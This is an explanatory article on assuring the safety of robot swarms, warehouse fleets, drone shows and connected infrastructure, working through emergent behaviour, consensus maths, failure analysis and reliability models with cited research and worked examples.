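# Safety and assurance of robot swarms and connected infrastructure

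## Swarms, connected infrastructure and what assurance means

A robot swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate through local sensing and communication, with no member directing the rest. Swarms belong to a wider class of systems in which many machines behave as one, such as robotaxi fleets, drone formations and the networked devices in buildings and power grids. Assurance is the planned work that gives justified confidence that such a system meets its requirements, especially those for safety.

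*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a small example in which robots staff a cloakroom at a public event. The robots carry guests' jackets in small boxes, store them and later return them. The event may have 50 guests or 10,000. Each robot has cameras, laser range sensors and a Bluetooth radio that reaches only nearby robots, so it can detect roughly where its neighbours are and what they are doing. No robot has information about the whole room. An operator chooses how many robots to deploy and sets their maximum speed, but there is little other central control. The cloakroom is a research case that uses a simulator and a laboratory arena four metres square.

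Suppose the robots in the cloakroom fall into lanes, some heading for the racks and others coming back. No robot is programmed to form lanes. They result from the shape of the room and from each robot steering around the others it meets. This is emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole group that is not in any single device's program and that arises from interactions among the devices and their surroundings. Swarm designers want emergent behaviour, since storing and returning a thousand coats is itself something only the group does, but traffic jams arise in the same way.

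When a robot's wheel motor wears out, the worn motor is a fault, meaning a defect or its cause. The robot stops and can no longer carry its box. This is a failure, meaning an inability to do what is required. If the radio still works, the robot goes on broadcasting its position and its neighbours go on reacting to it. The failure is then partial, because one function has been lost while others still influence the group. The neighbours queue behind the robot and block the way to an exit. The blocked exit is a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm, though nobody has been harmed yet. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe the same progression from one robot through its neighbourhood to the whole swarm, but warn that it is a simplification. In a real swarm, distinct events and causes can be hard to identify.

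Assurance, as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it, should give "adequate confidence that an entity will fulfil requirements for quality". In practice the work includes conformity to standards, certification, verification (checking the system against its requirements) and validation (checking that those were the right requirements). The result is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Because the argument depends on that use, a case for 20 robots serving 50 guests in a foyer provides very little evidence about the safety of 500 robots in an arena.

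### Who or what is in control

Unlike the cloakroom robots, most large groups of machines do not organise themselves. How people divide control over a group determines much of what an assurance team has to examine.

In a scripted formation, designers fix every movement in advance. Drone light shows are the clearest case. TechRadar's *China smashes drone display world record* describes 15,947 drones over the Chinese city of Liuyang, each on a programmed flight path. Two larger shows followed in 2026. On 3 February, the company EHang flew 22,580 drones in Hefei from a single computer, a record that DroneXL (2026) distinguishes from the record for the most drones overall. A show in Dujiangyan on 20 May holds the overall record with 33,615 drones, according to Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously*. The entry calls these drones a "single swarm"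 under "distributed control". As DroneXL explains the categories, "distributed" means that more than one computer controls the show, which can be done without any drone choosing its own position. The number of computers still matters for assurance, because a single computer is a single point of failure, while several must stay synchronised.

A fleet is a group of robots or vehicles that depend on a shared operator, plan or central service. Amazon announced its one millionth warehouse robot in mid-2025, spread over more than 300 sites, and the count was still above a million in October 2026. Most of these robots move goods, and only a few thousand are arms that pick items up, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), which draws on an interview with the head of Amazon's robotics business. For safety purposes, the million robots are not one fleet, because only robots on the same floor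 can get in one another's way. An even spread would put about 3,300 at each site. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, models such a floor as a network of locations through which robots travel on tasks from a "centralized coordinator".

Robotaxis are a looser sort of fleet. Each car steers itself, but the cars share software and staff. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Such growth also requires teleoperators, who assist cars from a distance (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Sharing software and staff exposes the fleet to what engineers call common-cause failure, in which many devices fail together because they share a component, an input, a service or a rule.

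Self-organising swarms have no central planner. Zhou and Hunt (2026) argue in *Facultative Swarming* that most physical swarms so far have done without one out of necessity. Cheap robots lack the radio range for central control, deep water and caves block communication, and planning becomes intractable with enough robots. Their standard example of scale is the Kilobot swarm, in which a thousand very simple robots assembled themselves into shapes. Central planning gives solutions that are better and that engineers can verify, but it breaks down when the communication channel saturates or fails. A swarm keeps working in those conditions, but with less efficiency and less of the formal verifiability that industrial certification requires.

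Some designs move between the two. In one that Zhou and Hunt discuss, the robots of a swarm elect temporary "brain" robots to supervise the others. Their own proposal instead starts with a centrally planned group that switches to self-organisation under stress. For each region of the workspace, the system compares the costs of the two modes. The cost of central control is the cost of carrying out the plan plus a weighted sum of current stresses, such as a congested radio channel or a suspected intrusion. The cost of self-organisation is the cost of using cruder local rules plus the expected cost of reconciling the region with the planner afterwards. In an invented example, the plan costs 10 and local rules cost 14 plus 3 for reconciliation, so the region stays under central control. If radio congestion then adds 9, central control costs 19 against 17 for self-organisation, and the region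 switches if the gap exceeds a set margin. A separate margin for switching back prevents the region from rapidly alternating between modes. Part of a warehouse can therefore be a swarm for a few minutes while the rest remains a fleet, and the safety case has to cover both modes and the switch between them.

No one designs the whole system in the last arrangement, connected infrastructure. It consists of buildings, grids and roads run through networked sensors and controllers, often with many owners. Much of it is called the Internet of Things (IoT). The devices affect one another through a shared medium, such as the power grid, even if they exchange no messages.

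Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 household heaters each draw 2 kilowatts when running and run a quarter of the time. If each follows its own schedule, the total stays close to 50 megawatts and seldom varies by more than one megawatt. If a cheap night tariff begins at eleven and every heater is set to start then, the total jumps to 200 megawatts within moments. This jump is emergent behaviour, which occurs even though every heater works perfectly and every owner has made a sensible choice. No company sold or tested the heaters as a single system, and none has the authority to switch them all off.

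The largest robot deployments of 2026 are scripted formations and centrally coordinated fleets. Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, called self-organisation "a concept rarely used in engineering". Six years later, Zhou and Hunt's examples of decentralised systems were still research demonstrations, such as the Kilobots and robots that build like termites. Devices on power grids far outnumber all of these robots, but nobody deployed them as one system. An assessor can learn little about a decentralised swarm from the good safety record of a centrally coordinated warehouse, and results from a thousand Kilobots on a table do not apply to robotaxis.

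### What "a single intelligence" can mean

Press accounts often describe a large group of robots as one mind in many bodies. Oddity Central's *Chinese Companny Sets New World Record with Over 22,000 Drones* (2026) credits the Hefei show to "swarm intelligence" that controlled the drones "as a single entity". The phrase can mean at least three things, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

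"Swarm" can mean a group that coordinates its behaviour, and there is plenty of evidence of such groups. The drones over Hefei formed lanterns and city skylines without colliding, although about 25 others had failed to take off. A single computer ran that show, whereas the Kilobots coordinated without a central computer, so coordination alone does not show how a group is controlled.

It can also mean one shared model that serves many robots. Robotaxis that run copies of the same driving software are one example. DeepFleet, a set of four neural networks that Amazon trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots, fits in a different way. Amazon likens it to a traffic management system for a city and expects it to make the robots' travel 10% more efficient. In the paper, the researchers tested only how well the networks predict movement. Each network forecast the next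 60 seconds of movement in seven days of data from seven warehouse floors held out of training.

The network that did best on most measures predicts one robot's next action from that robot's recent history and its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. Its forecast of the share of time that robots lose to one another was off by 3.4%, while a network more than nine times its size, which took in the whole floor as an image, was off by 187%. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in training data as well as in size, but it suggests that a model of individual robots and their neighbours can forecast the crowd better than one that takes in the whole floor at once.

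The remaining meaning, a group with goals that neither its designers nor its operators gave it, is the one that worries people. None of the systems described here offers evidence of such goals. In DeepFleet's equations, each robot's goal is a location on the floor, determined by a task that the coordinator issued. For the cloakroom, engineers pick the behaviour they want from the group and then search for individual rules that produce it. These groups do things that nobody intended, such as jamming a corridor, but that can happen without the group having a goal of its own. Neither piece of research set out to look for group goals, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that they are impossible. An assurance team can do its work without settling the question, because a blocked exit is just as dangerous whether or not the group had a goal of blocking it.

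### Why standards for one robot leave the group uncovered

Safety standards for robots were developed for single machines. ISO 13482 covers service robots, and ISO 10218 covers industrial ones. Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote in 2023 that these and related standards do not cover safety, or any similar property, at the level of the swarm.

A group of robots can be unsafe even when each one behaves as specified. Suppose a doorway is 1.5 metres wide and each robot is 0.4 metres wide (the dimensions are invented), and every robot is designed to stop when a person comes close. One stopped robot leaves 1.1 metres, which is enough to walk through, but three side by side leave only 0.3 metres and block the exit. Three robots can plausibly stop there together because the same approaching crowd halts all of them. A safe state is a condition that a device can enter after a failure without creating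 a new hazard. Standing still is a safe state for a lone robot on an open floor, but it creates a hazard when several robots do it in a doorway.

Testing one robot more thoroughly would not have found this problem, because it arises only between robots. DeepFleet measures congestion as the actual travel time minus the time the trip would have taken if robots could pass through one another, divided by the actual time. A trip that took 50 seconds but could have taken 40 has a delay of 20%. A robot tested alone scores zero, however long the test lasts. DeepFleet lists congestion, deadlocks and traffic waves as emergent phenomena of warehouse floors, so a central coordinator does not remove the problem, though it provides a place to manage it from.

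The process that the standards assume is also hard to apply to swarms. Abeywickrama and colleagues trace existing standards for autonomous systems to the V-model, which runs from requirements through design, implementation and testing to deployment. That works well when engineers can split a requirement for the whole into requirements for the parts, test the parts and put them together. "Keep the exits clear" is hard to split into duties for each robot, because whether one robot may stop depends on where the others have stopped. Newer guidance, including UL 4600 for autonomous products and a University of York method for machine-learning components called AMLAS, did not target swarms either, so the Bristol and York researchers adapted AMLAS into a process of their own.

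The gap is wider for some systems than for others. A drone light show has a script that someone can check before take-off, and a warehouse has a coordinator that belongs to one company. A swarm has only its local rules and the behaviour that results from them. The gap is wider still for the heaters on the grid, because each may have its own certificate but no one has a legal duty to examine their combined effect.

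### The order of the work

Assurance of a group begins with a model of its collective behaviour, because without one nobody can tell which device rules matter. The team then traces how failures spread: from a robot to its neighbours, through something that many devices share, by a cascade in which each failure adds load or disturbance that causes the next, or from a member that an attacker has taken over. From these findings, the team sets requirements for the whole group and for each device (in the cloakroom, these include permitted speeds near guests), then turns them into limits that each device enforces by itself. Verification follows before deployment, with monitoring and intervention during operation, and the safety case draws on all of these steps. Abeywickrama and colleagues divide the work for swarms into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, design of the emergent behaviour,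 verification and deployment. Each stage contributes its own part of the safety argument as the work proceeds. They also expect the team to return to earlier stages when, for example, a jam that first appears in simulation may mean reconsidering the requirements or the number of robots in the room.

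## How device-level rules produce collective behaviour

To model a group, an assessor starts from the rule that each device follows and works out what many devices following it do together. Reading the rule is seldom enough, because the group's behaviour can depend on a detail that looks minor in a single device. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, for example, Bjerknes and Winfield had a swarm of ten e-pucks (small two-wheeled laboratory robots) travel to an infrared beacon, although no robot could sense the beacon's direction.

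### A swarm that finds a beacon

Each robot has a ring of infrared sensors and follows four rules:

- It turns away from anything inside its avoidance radius.
- If it has made no such turn for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards its estimate of the centre of the group. All the robots flash infrared light 80 times a second, and each one estimates the direction of the others from which of its sensors pick up the flashing.
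- Its beacon sensor has only two states, lit and unlit. A robot that stands between the beacon and a neighbour leaves the neighbour in shade.
- While it is lit, it uses a slightly larger avoidance radius than it does in shade.

The first two rules keep the group together but give it no direction. Robots that come too close separate, and robots that stray turn back. The other two rules produce the movement. In an invented example, the avoidance radius is 6 centimetres for a lit robot and 4 for a shaded one, and a shaded robot is 5 centimetres behind a lit one. The lit robot turns away from the shaded one, and so towards the beacon. The shaded robot does not react because the lit one is outside its radius. After 2.5 seconds without a turn, it heads for the centre of the group, whose front has just moved forward. Many such exchanges move the group slowly towards the beacon. No single sensor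 can detect the beacon's direction, but the pattern of light and shade across the group contains it.

A lone robot has no neighbour to avoid and no group to turn towards, so light from the beacon does not guide it. Bjerknes and Winfield found by experiment, not by derivation from the rules, that the swarm needs at least five robots. Shading is a plausible reason. With only two robots, one shades the other only while both are in line with the beacon. The rest of the time both are lit and avoid each other at the same distance, so their movement favours neither direction. A larger group nearly always has some robots in shade.

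Larger groups also move more slowly. Ten robots averaged 12.4 centimetres a minute, and speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of robots. Forty robots with the same motors and program should therefore average 6.2 centimetres a minute and take 16 minutes to cover a metre instead of 8. Bjerknes and Winfield restrict the formula to groups of five or more because four robots do not travel to the beacon at all, although the formula would give them a speed of almost 20 centimetres a minute.

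### How devices come to agree

Many groups have to settle on a common value, such as a speed, a heading or the time. The usual method is for each device to keep moving its own value towards its neighbours' values. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi Agent Systems*, set out the theory. If the devices update in rounds, device i calculates its next value as

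xᵢ(next) = xᵢ + ε × Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

where the sum runs over its neighbours j, and ε is a step size that the designer chooses.

Suppose four robots are in a line, each in contact only with the robots next to it. Their speeds are 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres a second, and the step size is a quarter. In the first round, the slowest robot speeds up to 12.5 and the fastest slows to 37.5. The middle two do not change, because each has one neighbour that is 10 slower and one that is 10 faster, so the adjustments cancel. The gap between the fastest and slowest shrinks from 30 to 25, then to about 21, and takes 22 rounds to fall below 1.

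Adding a link between the two end robots turns the line into a ring. After one round the speeds are 20, 20, 30 and 30, and the gap falls below 1 in five rounds. Both groups approach 25, the average of the starting speeds. The review *Collective motion* (2010) gives the general result that devices that adjust continuously always converge on the average if the links run both ways and connect everyone. The value they converge on depends on the values the members send, so one false value can mislead the whole group.

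The difference in speed comes from the network's algebraic connectivity (λ₂), which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian matrix. This matrix has one row and one column for each device, with each device's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 wherever two devices have a link, and 0 elsewhere. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a particular pattern of values. λ₂ is 0.59 for the line and 2 for the ring. If the network splits into separate parts, λ₂ is zero and each part reaches its own agreement. On a fixed network, the speed of agreement is proportional to λ₂, according to *Multi-Agent Algorithms for Collective Behavior* (2021). *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) notes that a higher λ₂ also suggests better resistance to failures.

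Which devices are linked can matter more than how many links there are. In *Ultrafast Consensus in Small-World Networks*, Olfati-Saber raised the algebraic connectivity of a regular network by a factor of 1,000 or more without adding a link or a device. Owners of connected infrastructure can use this because the internet can link distant devices as easily as near ones. Swarm robots with short-range radios cannot link to distant robots, so their connectivity depends on where they are. A swarm strung out along a corridor will agree more slowly than the same swarm gathered in a room.

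Extra links can also prevent agreement. If the step size in the example is a half instead of a quarter, robots in a line still agree, but robots in a ring do not. The ring's speeds become 30, 20, 30 and 20 after one round, swap to 20, 30, 20 and 30 in the next, and alternate for ever, because each robot adjusts towards two neighbours and overshoots the average. An assessor therefore has to check the step size against both the best-connected and the worst-connected arrangements that the robots can form. A formula in *Topology for Distributed Inference on Graphs* shows that, even with a well-chosen step size, the line reaches agreement more slowly. Each round can cut disagreement to a third of its previous value in the ring, but only to about 71% in the line.

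### Sudden transitions

Some groups change abruptly when conditions change only slightly. The standard example is a flocking model that Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995. Simulated particles move at the same constant speed. At each step, every particle adopts the average direction of the particles within a fixed radius, including itself, plus a random error. This resembles the agreement rule, except that the particles' movement keeps changing which particles are neighbours.

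A swarm's alignment score is the length of the sum of its robots' velocity vectors, divided by the length that sum would have if all the robots were heading the same way. Four robots heading east score 1, and two heading east with two heading west score 0. If three head east and one heads north, the score is 0.79.

The particles settle on a common direction that nobody chose if the random errors are small, but their directions stay random and the score is close to zero if the errors are large. The change happens around a critical level of error, because alignment reinforces itself. Neighbours that already point the same way give a reliable average, which keeps the next step aligned. Above the critical level, errors break up aligned patches faster than the patches grow. Spreading the particles out has a similar effect, since each one then averages over fewer neighbours.

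Vicsek and colleagues saw alignment fall continuously to zero as the errors grew. In 2004 Guillaume Grégoire and Hugues Chaté simulated larger groups and found a sudden drop instead. The transition is less sharp in small groups, so a trial with 50 robots might show a gradual decline where 5,000 would lose their common direction all at once. Good results at three levels of sensor error are therefore weak evidence about a fourth, higher level. The assessor needs to test on both sides of the transition to locate it, and then set a safety margin. The model's critical value cannot be used for this because its particles have no bodies and cannot collide.

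### Models of the whole population

A simulation that follows every robot gets slower as the group grows. A population model instead counts the robots in each state, such as driving or avoiding a collision. For illustration, suppose that each second 5% of the driving robots begin an avoidance turn and 20% of the turning robots finish one. With 40 robots, the counts settle at 32 driving and 8 turning, because 1.6 robots per second, on average, then switch in each direction. The equations that describe how these counts change are called rate equations. They are based on a probabilistic state machine, which is a diagram of the states and the probabilities of moving between them.

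Winfield, Liu and colleagues built such a model in *Modelling a Wireless Connected Swarm of Mobile Robots* for robots that stay together by radio. Each robot drives forward and broadcasts its identity to others within 2 metres. Every three seconds it counts its neighbours. If the count has dropped below a threshold, the robot makes a U-turn. When the count recovers, it turns in a random direction, which stops the swarm from clumping. The model has a separate state for each combination of activity and number of neighbours. Its probabilities come from the geometry of sensor ranges and from the robots' motion, with no fitting to data.

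Winfield and colleagues compared the model with simulations of 40 robots at thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 neighbours. The model correctly predicted that the most common number of neighbours would be at or near the threshold. It also helped to explain why the swarm holds together. Robots with few neighbours are more likely to gain one than to lose one, while robots with many are more likely to lose one. The model takes as long to calculate for 10,000 robots as for 40.

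The model's errors matter for safety, however, because a model that describes the typical robot well can still miss the rare one that causes an accident. At thresholds of 10 and 15, a few robots in the simulations had no neighbours or almost none, but the model predicted no such robots. Winfield and colleagues think the most likely cause is the assumption that robots are spread evenly, which is least true at the edge of the swarm, where robots get lost. The model also assumes that robots turn instantly and that they gain or lose one neighbour at a time.

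The U-turn rule cannot stop the swarm from dividing in two when a single link joins the halves. Neighbour counts may not reveal the split, because every robot may still have plenty of neighbours. Algebraic connectivity would reveal it by dropping to zero, which is a reason to use more than one model.

Averages are most misleading for small groups. At the invented rates above, a fifth of the robots are turning at any moment on average, or one in a group of five. If the robots turn independently, three or more of the five will be turning about 6% of the time. For 40 robots, the chance that the same share (24 or more) are turning at once is negligible. An assessor who needs to know how often three robots stop in a doorway has to calculate the spread around the average or simulate the robots individually. Assuming independence is optimistic, because robots that meet in a doorway make one another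 turn.

### Temporary hierarchies

The temporary "brain" robots mentioned earlier are one way to make a swarm more predictable. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024), every robot starts as the brain of a group of one and has a map of the formation to build. When two groups meet, the robots settle which brain stays in charge and the groups merge. The connected robots form a tree, with sensor readings passing up to the brain and movement instructions passing down, although each robot communicates only with robots close by. If the brain fails, a nearby robot replaces it.

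Designers can then specify a formation directly instead of searching for local rules that produce it. Zhu and colleagues also proved that the robots settle stably into their target positions if they sense distances perfectly. In practice, the robots also need enough time to find one another and merge. In simulation, groups of up to 125 robots always formed within the time limit, but about 5% of trials with 125 to 220 robots and about 20% of trials with 220 to 250 exceeded it. Trials with real robots used at most 12. A safety case for this design needs the timing results as well as the proof, and must cover periods when groups merge, split or change brains.

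### Learned controllers

Designers can also train a neural network to control each robot. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, point out that such a network may do well in training and then fail when the layout or the crowding changes, and that it offers little explanation of why the group behaves as it does. Their own system, PhySwarm, limits what the network controls. The network sets three kinds of number, each within fixed bounds: how strongly a robot responds to influences such as targets and walls, how strongly robots spread out, and how readily they switch between phases of a task, such as searching and returning. These numbers enter an equation for the density ρ of robots in each phase:

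∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(uρ) + ∇·(D∇ρ) + R

The first term on the right moves robots at a preferred velocity u. The second spreads them out from crowded places with strength D. The last transfers robots between phases without changing their total number. Each robot implements the first two terms by driving at velocity u − (D/ρ)∇ρ, the preferred velocity plus a push away from crowded places.

An engineer can tell from these quantities that, for example, a jam formed because D was too low, but bounds on them do not guarantee a safe speed. Suppose D is 0.02 square metres a second and the density rises by 2 robots per square metre over each metre (invented figures). Where the density is 4 robots per square metre, the push is only 0.01 metres a second, but at the thin edge of the group, where the density is 0.1, it is 0.4 metres a second. Jin and colleagues add a small constant to the density so that the push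 cannot grow without limit, but an assessor would still want a separate cap on speed. The equation also treats the group as a continuous fluid, so it matches the robots exactly only in the limit of a very large group. That approximation needs checking on real groups, and the trials included real e-pucks as well as simulations.

### Language models as controllers

A language model can write a swarm's control program in advance or choose each robot's actions during the mission, and the two approaches affect predictability very differently. *LLM2Swarm* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2024) reports simulations of both.

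When a program is written in advance, engineers can read, simulate and freeze it before deployment, as they would code from a human programmer. Strobel and colleagues check the code's syntax first, then its behaviour, then its security. Checking behaviour still needed people. When given a video of robots wandering at random, ChatGPT-4o judged that the robots were flocking successfully. *CommandSwarm* (2026) describes a related approach in which language models turn spoken or written commands into behaviour trees, which are structured plans made of known actions. Software rejects malformed plans and unlisted actions before any robot moves. Such a filter can establish that every action is permitted, but not that the robots' actions are safe in combination.

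When a model chooses actions during the mission, much less is fixed beforehand. In one demonstration by Strobel and colleagues, simulated robots surveying a field for weeds also reported disabled wheels and an injured person, although nobody had told them to look for either. Their instructions let the robots decide whether to depart from their task. This makes the robots adaptable, but an assessor has no complete list of behaviours to examine. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that there is no guarantee the swarm will behave as intended.

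Early comparisons also found that swarms run by language models were slower and less consistent. In *LLM-Powered Swarms*, Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) ran a classic flocking program and a language-model version with three simulated agents for five steps. Thirty trials took 3.5 seconds with the classic program and 1,054 seconds with the language model, whose results also varied more. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave thirteen models only a local view of a grid. Sixteen agents did better than eight at pushing an obstacle, larger groups did worse at gathering food, and twelve agents were best at pursuit. Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. But group size affected each task differently, which is still a good reason to test swarms at the size the operator will deploy.

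Giving the language model a narrower role restores some predictability. In *LLM-Foraging* (Li, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots search for objects and bring them to a central zone. Conventional software handles movement and collision avoidance. The language model decides only what to do after a delivery, after an empty-handed return or during a long fruitless search, and it picks from two or three listed actions. If its answer is late, garbled or not on the list, the robot follows the conventional rule instead. Across 36 combinations of team size, arena and layout, the robots collected on average 70% more objects than robots using a conventional program tuned for only one combination.

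The model took 6.6 seconds on average to answer, during which a robot at its full speed of 0.3 metres a second could travel 2 metres. That delay is tolerable for choosing where to search next but far too long for avoiding a person. The robots needed the fallback only 3 times in 53,189 calls, so the model almost always gave a permitted answer in time. The fallback cannot catch a poor choice that is on the list of permitted answers, so this count does not measure whether the answers were good. If every robot runs the same model, many may make the same poor choice together.

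## Tracing how one robot's fault affects the swarm

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to study how one broken robot affects the others, which a model of healthy robots cannot show. FMEA starts from the parts of a system and works upwards. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes four steps: set the scope, list the ways each part can fail, work out the causes and effects of each failure, and rank the failures by risk. In a swarm, the analyst has to trace how each failure in a robot affects its neighbours' behaviour.

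### Six failures and five group behaviours

In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) analysed a swarm that finds and surrounds a beacon, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. The robots stay together by turning back when they lose radio contact with their neighbours. Winfield and Nembrini listed six hazards, H1 to H6, each a failure of some part of a robot, and worked out how each would affect five behaviours of the group if it occurred in under 5% of the robots.

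| What fails in a few robots | Staying together | Keeping the radio network connected | Moving to the beacon | Avoiding obstacles | Surrounding the beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: motors | No effect | No effect | Anchors the group | Anchors the group | Anchors the group |
| H2: radio | Lost robots | Lost robots | Lost robots | Lost robots | Lost robots |
| H3: avoidance sensors | No effect | No effect | No effect | Collisions | Collisions |
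| H4: beacon sensor | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| H5: control system | Lost robots | Lost robots | Anchors the group | Anchors the group | Anchors the group |
| H6: everything | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The bottom row is surprising. A robot that loses all power also stops transmitting, so the others go round it like any other obstacle. A robot with a dead radio wanders off, and the group carries on without it. A failed beacon sensor makes almost no difference, because the group's movement comes from the contrast between the many robots that sense the beacon and the many that do not. Control system failures are hard to predict. Winfield and Nembrini thought the robot would probably drive straight ahead and leave, but they entered the worst case, in which it stops or turns on the spot.

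A robot with dead motors and a working radio is harmless while the group stays where it is, and even helps keep the network connected. Once the group has to move, the stalled robot holds the others back because they try to stay in contact with it. Winfield and Nembrini called this anchoring and rated it the only serious effect.

Of the 30 cells, six show anchoring, nine show minor effects and 15 are harmless. Because the cells are not equally likely, the 24 minor or harmless ones don't necessarily account for 80% of failures. Winfield and Nembrini expected the motor drive to be a robot's least reliable part. A full FMEA accounts for likelihood by giving each failure a risk priority number, usually its severity times its likelihood times the difficulty of detecting it, each scored from 1 to 10. With invented scores, motor failure might get 8 × 5 × 7 = 280 and total failure 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. Motor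 failure scores high on difficulty of detection because the robot keeps broadcasting, so a neighbour that checks only for its signal finds nothing wrong.

Winfield and Nembrini judged severity by whether the swarm could still do its task, and they rated collisions as minor. But in a cloakroom full of guests, a robot that cannot detect obstacles may be the most dangerous one, even if the swarm delivers every coat on time. A safety assessor would have to redo the ratings by harm to people. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) does something like this. It treats a total loss of navigation as hazardous because the drone may crash, while a missed search target only makes the search less effective.

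The list also omits a radio that works perfectly but transmits wrong data, although H2 covers one that cannot send or receive. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) notes that frequent communication can spread faulty information quickly, and that a single robot producing it can severely disrupt a swarm.

### How a stalled robot holds back the others

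Bjerknes and Winfield measured anchoring with the ten e-pucks that travel to an infrared beacon. Those robots coordinate by infrared flashes instead of radio, but the effect is the same. A robot whose motors have failed keeps flashing, so its neighbours still include it when they estimate the group's centre.

A simplified example with invented distances shows how strongly stalled robots can pull on a working one. Suppose a robot has four moving neighbours 10 centimetres ahead of it and one stalled robot 20 centimetres behind. The average position of its neighbours is 4 centimetres ahead, so it keeps going forward, though the forward pull is weaker than it would be without the stalled robot. With two stalled robots behind it, the average is the robot's own position. If it has dropped back far enough to sense only one moving neighbour and one stalled one, the average is 5 centimetres behind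 it and it turns round, which is why stragglers are the most likely to be drawn back to stalled robots.

Bjerknes and Winfield compared complete failures, in which the robot stops working entirely, with partial ones, in which only the motors fail. They ran each case ten times and timed how long the rest of the group took to get clear of the failed robots. The baseline is the time the group would need to leave a robot behind if the failure did not slow the group.

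| Failure | Mean time to get clear | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s | 174 s |
| One complete failure | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two complete failures | 453 s | 172 s |
| One partial failure | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two partial failures | 1,279 s | Not given |

One dead robot delayed the group by about a minute, well within the normal variation between runs, but a robot that lost only its motors delayed it by more than nine minutes. In one run with a motor failure, the robot stalled at about 450 seconds and the last robot to escape got out at about 1,150 seconds. One healthy robot never escaped and kept circling the stalled one.

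With two partial failures, the swarm reached the beacon in only six runs out of ten, and in those six as many as three healthy robots stayed behind. The average recovery time of 1,279 seconds probably understates the damage, because it can't include groups that never got clear. With two complete failures, the swarm always recovered.

### Why more robots can mean less reliability

Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period. The simplest model of a swarm assumes that it works as long as at least one robot works. If each robot fails independently with probability q, all N fail with probability q^N, and the swarm's reliability is 1 − q^N. Three robots that each fail one time in ten would have a reliability of 0.999, and adding robots would always increase it.

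That model does not fit a swarm whose robots cannot find the beacon alone. Winfield and Nembrini also modelled the opposite extreme, in which a single robot with dead motors makes the whole swarm fail. If each robot has a 0.1% chance of motor failure and a 10% chance of total failure, the most reliable swarm has three or four robots, and a swarm of 100 has a reliability of only about 0.90. They cautioned that this result ignores the possibility that the group breaks free of the failed robot.

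Bjerknes and Winfield used a model between these extremes. A k-out-of-N system works as long as at least k of its N parts do. Let p be the chance that one robot still works after time t. If failures strike at a constant average rate, p = e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time before failure. The chance that a particular set of i robots works and the others do not is pⁱ(1 − p)^(N−i). There are C(N, i) ways to choose such a set, so adding up every acceptable number of working robots gives

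R = Σ C(N, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(N−i), for i from k to N

They took M as 8 hours, from a study that tracked 13 robots of various makes for two years, because nobody had systematic data for e-pucks. The swarm needs five working robots to move towards the beacon, so k = 5. A swarm of ten then has a reliability above 0.99 for the first 100 minutes, but only 0.29 after eight hours. A swarm of twenty would still have a reliability of 0.91 after eight hours, so in this version of the model adding robots helps greatly.

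The picture changes once recovery takes time. Bjerknes and Winfield reasoned that a failed robot may be anywhere in the group, so on average the group has to travel half its own diameter to leave the robot behind. The diameter grows with the square root of N, while the speed shrinks with the square root of N, as their earlier measurements had shown. With D and C as constants for the particular swarm,

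recovery time = (D√N / 2) ÷ (C / √N) = (D / 2C) × N

Recovery time is therefore proportional to the number of robots. Ten robots took 879 seconds to leave one stalled robot, which gives 87.9 seconds per robot. Bjerknes and Winfield also raised k from five robots to 90% of the swarm, because ten robots always recovered from one partial failure but often did not recover from two.

For ten robots, p over one recovery period is e^(−879/28,800), or 0.970. The chance that all ten still work at the end is 0.737, and the chance that exactly nine do is 0.228, so the reliability is about 0.97. The same calculation for larger swarms gives:

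| Robots | Recovery time | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Average failures in that time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 879 s | 1 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1,758 s | 2 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 3,516 s | 4 | 4.6 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 8,790 s | 10 | 26 | Under 0.001 |

The third and fourth columns show why the collapse happens. Doubling the swarm doubles the number of failures it can tolerate, but the average number of failures nearly quadruples, because twice as many robots have twice as long to fail. At about 35 robots, the average starts to exceed the number the swarm can tolerate. With more reliable robots, this still happens, but at a larger swarm size. When Bjerknes and Winfield tripled the mean time before failure to 24 hours, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 grew from 20 robots to 70.

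### How far the calculation can be trusted

Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that all the measurements come from ten robots. The 90% rule is the weakest part of the extrapolation, and nobody has tested it with ten stalled robots in a swarm of 100. A stalled e-puck influences only the robots near it, so ten scattered through the swarm might each trap a few neighbours while the rest move on, but ten stalled close together might trap far more.

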